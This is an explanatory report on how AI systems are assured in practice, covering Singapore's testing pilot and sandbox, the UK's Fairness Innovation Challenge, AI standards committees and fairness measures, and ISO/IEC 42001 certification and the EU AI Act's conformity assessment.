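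The organisers said they were building on practitioners' experience, not on academic research, but some of the methods came from research or law. One tester calculated impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined for a candidate-screening tool, as New York's auditors do. The developers of Ragas, a toolkit that scores how faithful an answer is to its source documents, gave advice. Practitioners also learned that tests with the same name can measure different things. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), some faithfulness measures check that the source supports an answer, and others check only that the source does not contradict it. If a refund agent promised free return postage and the policy document did not cover postage, the agent would fail the first kind of test and pass the second.

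The most instructive case was at Changi General Hospital, where an application summarised patients' medical reports and recommended how often to check on them. If another model compares the final summary with a doctor's version, it can give a high score to a summary that is nearly all correct but useless because it miscounts the polyps in a colonoscopy report. The testing firm, Softserve, therefore added two checks. It compared the facts the application extracted with the correct ones, and it worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guideline. Ordinary code could do both checks, so the hospital depended less on a language model's judgement.

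The pilot also produced figures on how much work was involved, which research papers seldom include. Many of the pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Most testers used a few hundred cases, too few to show that a failure rate is far below 1 per cent.

The testers lacked some of the statistical knowledge they needed. In an article printed with the results, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI understated the number of prompts needed to catch a rare failure. He or she wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence. That level of confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts, and 10,000 would give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing the failure even once. A buyer who relied on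 the smaller number would think the application much safer than the tests had shown.

Only the pairs know the test results. IMDA and the Foundation chose not to see them, which probably made it easier to recruit volunteers. The two organisations could therefore report how testers worked and what problems they met, but not how many applications failed or whether anyone fixed them.

The same rule applies in the permanent scheme that followed in July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes engagements of up to three months that end in a published case study. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) tells participants that results stay between the deployer and the tester, and that testers may use the scheme to win business, particularly if they have already done one test for free. A tester who hopes for a contract has a reason to please the deployer,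 and outsiders can't check the results because they are confidential.

By May 2026 the total had reached 30 applications, which probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists that group. Three of its deployers, including Changi General Hospital, had taken part in the pilot, and each returned with a different tester. Their return is modest evidence that they found the pilot worthwhile. The only university in the group took part as a client. The medical school at Nanyang Technological University had a firm test a voicebot that teaches students empathy and how to prioritise patients. Singapore has since announced an accreditation scheme for testers and proposed an international standard for testing generative AI.

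### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

Universities had a bigger part in the UK's trials. DSIT launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023 to fund new ways of finding and reducing bias. The UK government argued that many existing audit tools came from the United States and often did not fit British law, under which a correction that favours a disadvantaged group could count as positive discrimination. The Open University says that 75 teams applied. Four won and shared more than £465,000, or over £500,000 according to DSIT's later roadmap. Their work ended in March 2025.

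| Team | System | Whose system | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open University | OUAnalyse, which predicts students' progress and alerts tutors | Its own, in daily use | Gender and disability bias that varied between modules |
| King's College London | Foresight, a model on trial for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital | Its own | Worse predictions for patients with short records |
| Alan Turing Institute | FinBERT, which judges the sentiment of financial text | Another developer's | No significant gap between Global North and South, but unstable predictions |
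| Coefficient Systems, with Bays Consulting | Nine language models, asked to rank CVs | Other developers' | Racial and gender bias that varied with the job |

Two of the winners are universities, one is the national institute for data science and AI, and one is a company. Coefficient's project had the clearest design. The team wrote near-identical CVs, gave them names associated with different ethnic groups and sexes, and had each model rank the CVs for a job 200 times. Social scientists have long tested human employers this way. Because only the name changed, it had to be the cause of any consistent difference in ranking. One model favoured women for a human-resources job and men for a software job. But the team tested general language models, not the recruitment products that employers buy, many of which are closed to outsiders.

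The Open University's trial was the most realistic of the four because it used a live system that supports more than 200,000 students. The team chose two measures of bias that matched its concern about unequal results between groups. It also learned from focus groups that tutors generally trusted the alerts but used their own judgement as well, which a purely technical test would have missed.

The government offered a hospital model to outside teams as a test case, and a team from King's won that strand of the competition. The model's training data reflected a history of doctors missing cardiac arrest in women, so the team redesigned the model and built clinical guidelines into it. Clinicians then agreed with the new model in about 90 per cent of test cases. This is weak evidence that the bias has gone, because clinicians who tend to miss cardiac arrest in women would agree with a model that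 does the same. King's was also assessing its own redesign.

DSIT says in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) that all four projects found some level of bias, and takes this as a sign of how common bias is. Four projects chosen by competition can't show that. The Turing team's result also doesn't fit the summary well, because the team found no significant difference between the two groups of countries it compared. It did find that adding a strongly positive statement or a large number to a text could change FinBERT's output, which is a weakness that a fraudster might exploit but is not bias against a group.

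### The AI Assurance Innovation Fund

In September 2025 DSIT announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of assuring highly capable systems. The fund is more than 20 times larger than the UK's previous scheme, and DSIT said the first round would open to applicants in spring 2026.

The only award publicly tied to the Fund appears to have come before that. In January 2026 the government put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls the centre a "central pillar" of the Fund. It is unclear whether the money comes out of the £11 million. If it does, about £500,000 is left for other recipients, roughly what the Fairness Innovation Challenge cost. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), last updated in late July, still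 describes the £11 million as money for research, pilots and prototypes, and lists no winners. So far the only known recipient is a public laboratory, and no university has a named award.

### What a fair comparison would take

All these trials relied on organisations that volunteered. This probably makes the methods look easier to use than they are, since the software vendors that withheld data from New York's auditors are unlikely to have volunteered. None of the trials compared assessed systems with similar ones that had not been assessed, and they covered far too few systems for such a comparison to have worked.

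Suppose half of all AI projects fail their users, and a good assurance method would cut that share to 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 93 assessed projects and 93 unassessed ones. Singapore took about 15 months to test 30 applications, so at that pace testing 93 would take almost four years.

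A cheaper trial could at least measure whether assessors find a system's faults. Researchers could plant known faults in a copy of a system, for instance by giving the refund agent a few wrong rules, and have several firms test it separately. They could then compare how many faults each firm found, how often the firms agreed and how long the work took. At least two of Singapore's deployers already let their testers into a staging environment, a copy of the live system. Measurement institutes send the same physical sample to several laboratories and compare the results, so the new centre at NPL would be a sensible place to try a similar trial.

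## Technical standards: how research findings become written requirements

The testers in Singapore's trials and the auditors in New York made many of their own decisions about data, measures and sample sizes, so buyers can't easily compare one engagement with another. Technical standards reduce that freedom. A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, methods or definitions. Companies can usually choose whether to follow one, although some laws reward those that do. A researcher whose method gets into a standard can reach every assessor in a market, but the process is slow and there are already many standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and describes companies that are unsure which to follow.

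### Four kinds of standard

| Kind | What it fixes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | What terms mean | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology |
| Process | How an organisation goes about its work | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI |
| Measurement | How to test a property and calculate the result | ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring how well classifiers and similar systems perform |
| Performance | What result a system has to achieve | NIST's 2017 rules for logging in to US government services, which allowed biometric systems at most one false match in 1,000 |

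Other kinds of standards depend on foundational standards. For example, the telecoms standards body ETSI arranged its AI security requirements around the life-cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989.

Performance standards for AI are rare. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 44 published standards from ISO/IEC's AI committee and 48 in preparation. Judging by their titles, none of the major ones it lists is a performance standard.

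NIST could set a limit because its rule covered one narrow task, and a false match is easy to count. The right limit for the hospital's triage tool depends on how many doctors are on duty, how well the nurses already sort patients and how much harm a false alarm does. An international committee can't know any of this. By setting a limit, it would also be deciding how much risk patients should bear, which is a political judgement.

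Pass marks also meet commercial resistance. A definition rarely threatens a company's business, but some companies on the committee have products that would fail a pass mark. Because committees work by consensus, those companies can accept a list of measures but hold out against a required score. CDEI suggested that standards bodies agree on the measures and leave the acceptable level to each setting. This avoids the dispute, but someone else then has to set the level.

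### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC's AI committee, SC 42, dates from 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the UK, so researchers who want to take part have to ask their national body to appoint them as experts.

A new ISO standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the members that vote are in favour and at least five promise to supply experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until the members reach consensus, meaning that no important interest still opposes a substantial part of the text. The national bodies then have 12 weeks to consult at home and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the group makes technical changes after that, there is a final eight-week vote. ISO allows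 18 to 36 months for the whole process.

The European committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, works in a similar way, but the European Commission requests the standards to support a law and, when they are finished, decides whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a cited standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

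In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the committee, where they explain the law but don't draft the standards. It said that in February 2025 about a dozen officials, some from its Joint Research Centre, had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

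The committee was already late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), small groups of existing members would finish the drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. If the vote was skipped, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the change could undermine consensus.

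The change matters to researchers because the enquiry is the only stage at which people without a seat on a committee can comment. If an academic finds a mistake in a test method at that point, it might not be corrected until after the method has become part of European law. CEN and CENELEC also stopped registering proposals unrelated to the EU's AI Act until the enquiry on the Act's standards was over, which delayed new ideas from research.

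Researchers have most influence in the working groups, where the structure of a standard is still open. For example, WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) describes how the human rights organisation joined JTC 21 through BSI in March 2026 and proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarks in AI-generated images.

Governments have a faster route into standards than academics do. The UK consulted on a code of practice for AI cyber security in 2024. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that by December 2025 ETSI had turned the code and earlier government guidelines into a European standard. The committee started from a finished text with government backing, which academics seldom have.

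### Fairness measures and ISO/IEC TR 24027

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, used a different measure of fairness, replying that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

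Later that year Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed two more precise measures in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Under equality of opportunity, people who ought to get the favourable result get it at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds also requires that people who ought not to get it receive it at the same rate in every group.

Suppose the triage tool assesses 1,000 older patients, of whom 100 are critically ill, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 50 are critically ill. In both groups, it marks 90 per cent of the critically ill patients and 10 per cent of the others as urgent.

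| Measure | What it compares | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | Share of critically ill patients marked urgent | 90% | 90% |
| Predictive equality | Share of other patients wrongly marked urgent | 10% | 10% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients marked urgent | 18% | 14% |
| Predictive parity | Share of urgent marks that are correct | 50% | 32% |

The tool satisfies the first two measures, and therefore equalised odds, but fails the other two. Younger patients even have an impact ratio of 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78, which is below the four-fifths line. The reason is that critical illness is less common among them:

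share of urgent marks that are correct = (*h* × *c*) ÷ (*h* × *c* + *f* × (1 − *c*))

Here *h* is the share of critically ill patients the tool catches, *f* is its false alarm rate and *c* is the share of the group that is critically ill. If *h* and *f* are the same for both groups but *c* differs, the result must also differ between them. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, published proofs of such conflicts in 2016. An auditor therefore has to choose which measure matters.

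SC 42 published *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* as ISO/IEC TR 24027 in November 2021. The report defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. Bias in this sense can be harmless, and the report calls the harmful kind "unwanted bias". It treats fairness as a separate idea that varies with the setting and remains contested.

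The committee's document has headings for the fairness measures equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, but none for predictive parity, the measure Northpointe relied on. It doesn't rank the measures, say how large a gap is acceptable or give a rule for choosing between measures that conflict, so it leaves open the academic disagreement that matters most to an auditor.

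This was probably the most that countries with different discrimination laws could agree on. A technical report ("TR") informs readers and can't contain requirements. A committee can approve one by a simple majority, without the full enquiry.

BSI uses the document in its Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, which checks whether a client's AI system performs as intended. According to DSIT, the document standardises how BSI measures bias. DSIT suggests that a future certificate against the document could show buyers that audits are consistent and replicable. The present text could not support that, because two auditors could both follow it and disagree about the triage tool if one reported equalised odds and the other demographic parity. A buyer needs to know which measure the auditor used, why, and how large a gap the auditor would accept.

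The European Commission has a stricter checklist for standards that support its laws. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible, so a list of measures with no rule for choosing among them would not meet it. SC 42 has since published a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), and JTC 21 is drafting a European standard, prEN 18283, that is meant to include requirements as well as measures. Even if prEN 18283 appears in early 2027, the 2016 debate will have taken more than ten years to produce a European requirement.

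### Who takes part

Nobody has published a reliable count of the academics on these committees. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on JTC 21 and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent from civil society.

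The two figures may not conflict, since a self-employed consultant could count as independent in one and as industry in the other. The Commission gave neither a breakdown nor a response rate, so its figure is weak evidence of balance. Head counts also don't measure how much work each member does. WITNESS describes rooms filled overwhelmingly by company representatives, because few public-interest groups can spare the time.

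Cost is one barrier to academics taking part in standards work. Employers normally pay for an expert's time and travel, and some national standards bodies, including Germany's, charge for a committee seat. The EU gives annual grants to organisations that represent consumers, the environment, workers and small firms in all kinds of standards work, from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small firms. Universities get no equivalent grant, though an EU-funded project, StandICT.eu, has made small grants to individual experts, some of them academics.

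Academics may also struggle to find out how to get involved. In a survey for the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of 14 member states said they had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standards work.

Standards work offers little reward to researchers whose careers depend on publications. Standards don't name their authors, and experts transfer the exploitation rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC. Committee members must keep working documents confidential and may not reveal who said what. A researcher could spend three years improving a test method and have nothing to cite. In 2023 the European Commission recommended that universities give credit for standards work, which suggests that many did not.

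The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that turning law into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build the systems. Companies are also the main users of the specifications, and a test that no company could carry out would not protect anyone. The Commission decided against using the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

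That is a good reason to let companies take part, but a poor reason to keep members' affiliations secret. Readers who know that a rival's engineer wrote a clause can judge it accordingly. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

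### Bodies that link research and standards

The UK's AI Standards Hub, launched in 2022, is a joint project of the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and NPL. It runs training, events and a searchable database of AI standards, which help researchers find out how to get involved in standards work but don't give them time to attend meetings.

NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement could contribute more directly by checking whether different laboratories get the same result from the same measure. Evidence that they do would make a standard that uses the measure much harder to dispute.

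In the United States, NIST announced a "zero drafts" project in 2025, under which it collects comments from anyone, writes a first draft and gives it to a standards body. Researchers can therefore influence the text before a committee exists, much as the British government did with its security code, although the committee can still rewrite the draft.

### The EU standards in late 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre attributed the slow progress partly to difficulty agreeing on what each standard should cover. JTC 21 also couldn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it was, because the Commission found that the standard's aims and concept of risk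 differed from the Act's.

So far, one standard has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. EN 18286 is a process standard, so a provider that follows it gains a presumption that its quality management system complies with the Act, but not that its product is accurate or unbiased.

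The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes all the other standards as still in development. They cover risk management, data quality, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, the subjects on which research has most to offer. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

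An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Those dates hold even if the standards are not ready. WITNESS expects the remaining standards by early 2027. If citation takes about three months, as it did for EN 18286, companies would have roughly half a year to put them into practice before the first deadline.

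## Certification and accreditation: what a certificate attests

Buyers need someone to certify that a company follows a standard. For AI, the best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a process standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. The auditor examines the organisation and does not have to test any of its models.

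### From application to certificate

In October 2025 the US audit firm A-LIGN certified Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells software for automating office work. As is normal, the certificate is public but the audit report is confidential. The rules for such audits are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds rules for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the clauses of both in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

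The applicant starts by proposing a scope, which can be narrow. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a single department can count as the organisation. The applicant also doesn't have to develop AI. ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025) offers sample wording for a company that only uses a hosted platform. The retailer with the refund agent could therefore get a certificate for how it manages the agent without having built any of it.

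In stage 1 the auditors read the company's documents. SIS Certifications' *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024) lists documents for applicants, including a manual, a description of the organisation's role, the needs of interested parties and a statement of commitment from top management. The most informative document is the statement of applicability, which records which of the standard's 38 controls the company uses and why it leaves out the others. The certifier then decides whether the company is ready for stage 2.

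Stage 2 tests whether the system works in practice. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and sample their records. In NABCB's text of ISO/IEC 42006, one objective of this stage is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The client therefore writes many of the criteria the auditors apply.

Suppose the refund agent's maker has a policy of testing each new version on 300 past conversations and having a manager sign off the results. The auditors pick several versions and ask for the test reports and signatures. If a signature is missing, they record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). If the paperwork is in order, the maker passes on this point, although 300 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just below 1 per cent. The auditors can ask whether 300 tests are enough for the risks the maker has identified, but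 the standard sets no minimum.

The certifier cannot grant a certificate until it has checked that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the client's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have known faults. Someone other than the auditors decides whether to grant the certificate, and the audit report has to warn that the auditors saw only a sample of the evidence.

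The client can also withhold information, such as source code or raw data. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether anything will be unavailable, and goes ahead if it concludes that it can still audit the management system adequately. This is reasonable for an examination of procedures, but a company can therefore earn a certificate without showing the certifier the data behind its models.

### What a reader can learn from the certificate

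A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere covers all the AI-based products that the company delivers to customers from its own cloud accounts, including features that use other companies' language models. It does not seem to cover customers who run the software on their own servers.

The certificate gives the version and date of the statement of applicability but not its contents, so a reader can't tell which controls the company left out. It lists the company's roles as AI provider and AI user, although the scope includes "custom homegrown models". ServiceNow, another business software company, also uses models it developed itself, and its certificate lists it as a producer and provider. These roles help determine which controls apply, and a buyer would have to ask for the full statement to understand the difference.

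A-LIGN's certificate states that it "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification*, a certifier's page for potential clients, states that certification does not guarantee that an AI system is free from bias or error.

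Marketing can overstate what a certificate attests. Elmer (2025), in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, writes that the certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards", while a footnote limits it to the management system. PwC Canada (2026) launched its certification service by saying that organisations had until then lacked a clear, independent way to prove that their AI was trustworthy. A certifier's contract must forbid clients from implying that it has certified a product, and the certifier must act if they do. ServiceNow's sentence is hard to reconcile with that rule.

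AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, is more accurate. It describes the certificate as validation that the company is taking proactive steps to manage risks, and states that using a certified service does not make a customer certified.

### Surveillance visits

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once in each calendar year between full audits, and the first visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Automation Anywhere's first visit was due by 21 October 2026, with another in 2027 and a full audit before the certificate expires on 21 October 2028. The yearly visits can be partial, but they always cover complaints, the company's internal audits, its corrections of earlier nonconformities and its use of the certification mark.

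Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS received its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The auditors therefore found nothing wrong in the part of the management system they sampled, but this result doesn't show how often an AWS model gives a wrong answer.

Between visits, the client has to report any change that might affect its management system. The rules give examples such as new owners, the departure of key staff and a change of scope, but not a new version of a model. A company that followed its own procedure for replacing models could replace every model it sells and reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

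### Who checks the certifier

Certifiers of AI management systems can get accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or, in the United States, from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). The accreditor's assessors first compare the certifier's procedures with the rules. The checklist used by India's accreditation body, NABCB, has a column where the certifier names the document that meets each clause and another where the assessors accept or reject it. Assessors also watch the certifier's auditors at work. UKAS did this in the UK, the United States, China and India during its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001.

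ISO/IEC 42006 is mostly about competence and conflicts of interest, and it supplements the general rules (ISO, 2025). Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, as well as 24 hours of training and experience of other audits. To lead a team, an auditor normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information-security audits can count instead, because few people have the right experience yet.

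Academic research has a small place in these rules. The audit team has to know about bias in AI, in particular ISO/IEC TR 24027, the technical report that lists the fairness measures researchers proposed, but the auditors don't have to calculate any of those measures. Ten years after the academic debate over fairness, its main effect on this kind of certification is to give auditors background knowledge for checking whether a company has a procedure for dealing with bias.

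The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those for New York's bias audits. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Auditors can point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. However, the client chooses and pays the certifier, which in turn pays the accreditation body. The rules require certifiers to manage that financial pressure but do not remove it.

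ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI reported 15 applicant and accredited certifiers early on. UKAS took longer, with seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more in progress in September 2025. BSI was the first of them to be accredited, which it announced on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes the pilot as complete and applications as open.

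Neither UKAS nor ANAB publishes a running total, but both have searchable directories. At least seven certifiers have announced accreditation from one or both. UKAS has accredited ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, 2026) and LRQA. ANAB has accredited Schellman, DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026) and Perry Johnson Registrars. BSI (2026), already accredited by UKAS and the Dutch Accreditation Council, added ANAB accreditation in March 2026.

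Older certificates may predate any international rule on how much an auditor of an AI company should know about AI. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system, and AWS's certificate is two months older. Schellman already had ANAB's accreditation, but ISO/IEC 42006, which set such a rule, did not yet exist. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the applicable rules.

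### Newer schemes for products and agents

BSI and AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, now offer schemes that examine a single product. BSI launched two in October 2026, alongside the tests of language-model applications described earlier. Biometric Update reports that one is for high-risk biometric systems and the other assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | BSI product risk | BSI biometric | AIUC-1 |
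|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management system | One product, model, module or system | One high-risk biometric system | One AI agent |
| Criteria | The standard and the client's own policies | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | Requirements of the EU AI Act | AIUC's own standard |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews, sampled records | How the client identifies, controls and manages the product's risks | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data | Adversarial tests, and an audit of policies and records |
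| Who issues the certificate | A certifier | BSI | BSI, if it gains official status | AIUC |
| Who checks the issuer | An accreditation body | None announced | A national authority | None announced |
| Renewal | Yearly visits, full audit every three years | None announced | At most four years under the Act | Tests every quarter, audit every year |

BSI's product-risk scheme is closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to what a buyer wants to know. Successful clients receive a certificate, a technical report and the right to use a BSI mark. But both of the scheme's reference documents only advise organisations on how to think about risk. They contain no requirements that a product could fail, so BSI has to decide how much risk management is enough. Two certifiers using the same documents could set different thresholds.

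AIUC-1 handles changing models best. If a vendor updates its agent every month, it will release about three versions between AIUC's tests, compared with 12 between ISO surveillance visits. AIUC also tests the agent itself, which ISO auditors don't have to do.

AIUC-1's weakness is that AIUC writes the standard, authorises the audit firms, runs the tests and issues the certificate. Schellman's announcement calls the firm an "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1 and an "accredited" certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. "Authorized" means that AIUC approves of the firm, while "accredited" means that an outside body has checked it. Schellman also says that it provides "certification guidance". Under the ISO rules, that could easily count as consulting, as could the help that AIUC staff give vendors before testing them.

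AIUC has a financial incentive to certify carefully, because it also insures agents and loses money if one that it passed too easily causes an expensive accident. An ISO certifier has no comparable stake. But this incentive only covers losses that customers insure and can trace to the agent, so it does little for a person who receives a biased answer and never finds out.

### The EU's conformity assessment

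These schemes are voluntary. The EU AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, but in most cases it lets providers assess themselves. In seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and education, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies and attaches the CE mark. Providers can therefore assess their own hiring tools under the Act, whereas New York requires an outside auditor for some hiring tools.

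The eighth area is biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising their emotions, but it excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A provider of a listed biometric system may do its own assessment only if it has followed harmonised standards, the European standards that the Commission has cited in support of the Act, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated for this work. The Commission has so far cited only the quality management standard, EN 18286, so these providers would currently need a notified body.

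AI in products that already need outside approval, such as software that reads medical scans, takes a third route. The notified body that checks the product will check the AI requirements at the same time.

The biometric procedure, set out in Annex VII of the Act, goes much further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documents. It can see the training and test data, require more tests, and run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial change to the system.

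The supply of notified bodies is uncertain. BSI's biometric scheme is a pilot that helps clients prepare, because BSI does not yet have the status to issue the official certificate. DEKRA gained accreditation for the same kind of work from the Dutch Accreditation Council in March 2026. Accreditation shows that a firm is competent, but its legal authority comes from designation as a notified body, which DEKRA had not announced by October.

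The postponement of the Annex III deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 gives more time to notified bodies as well as the standards committees. Notified bodies need it because a provider that must use one can't legally sell a new system without the body's certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not substitute for that certificate. EVS, Estonia's standards body, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard too, but the Commission has not cited it for the Act.

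### Whether a certified process produces a better system

ISO/IEC 42001 is based on the assumption that an organisation with good procedures will build or use AI more safely. The oldest certificates are less than three years old, too recent for a long-term comparison of certified and uncertified companies. Studies of the older standards on which ISO/IEC 42001 was modelled have found mixed but not discouraging results.

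*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and workforces grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The study supports the view that certification is good for business, but it did not measure whether the companies' products were any better.

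In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 US industrial sites and found that those certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than the others did. Cleaner firms may be more likely to seek certification. The researchers tried to correct for this, but statistical correction can't fully replace a randomised trial. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that, among sites with the same certificate, those that used the standard in their daily work performed better than those that had adopted it mostly on paper.

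Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally the factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. The audits measured emissions rather than management systems, but ISO/IEC 42001 clients choose and pay their certifiers, as the Gujarat factories normally did.

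These findings may not carry over to AI. A factory that follows the same procedure repeatedly usually gets much the same product, whereas a developer can follow one careful procedure twice and get two models that behave differently. Researchers would also struggle to repeat Potoski and Prakash's study for AI. Regulators collect emissions figures from both certified and uncertified factories, but there is no equivalent record of how often companies' AI systems fail.

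### The case for certifying what auditors can check

Supporters of process certificates can reply that the alternatives are not ready. Benchmarks often fail to measure what their names suggest, and few assurance methods have been properly trialled. Auditors know how to check whether a company has a list of its AI systems, whether someone is responsible for each one and whether anyone reads the complaints. A process certificate also remains relevant when the model changes, and it can cover dozens of systems that the company could not afford to test one by one.

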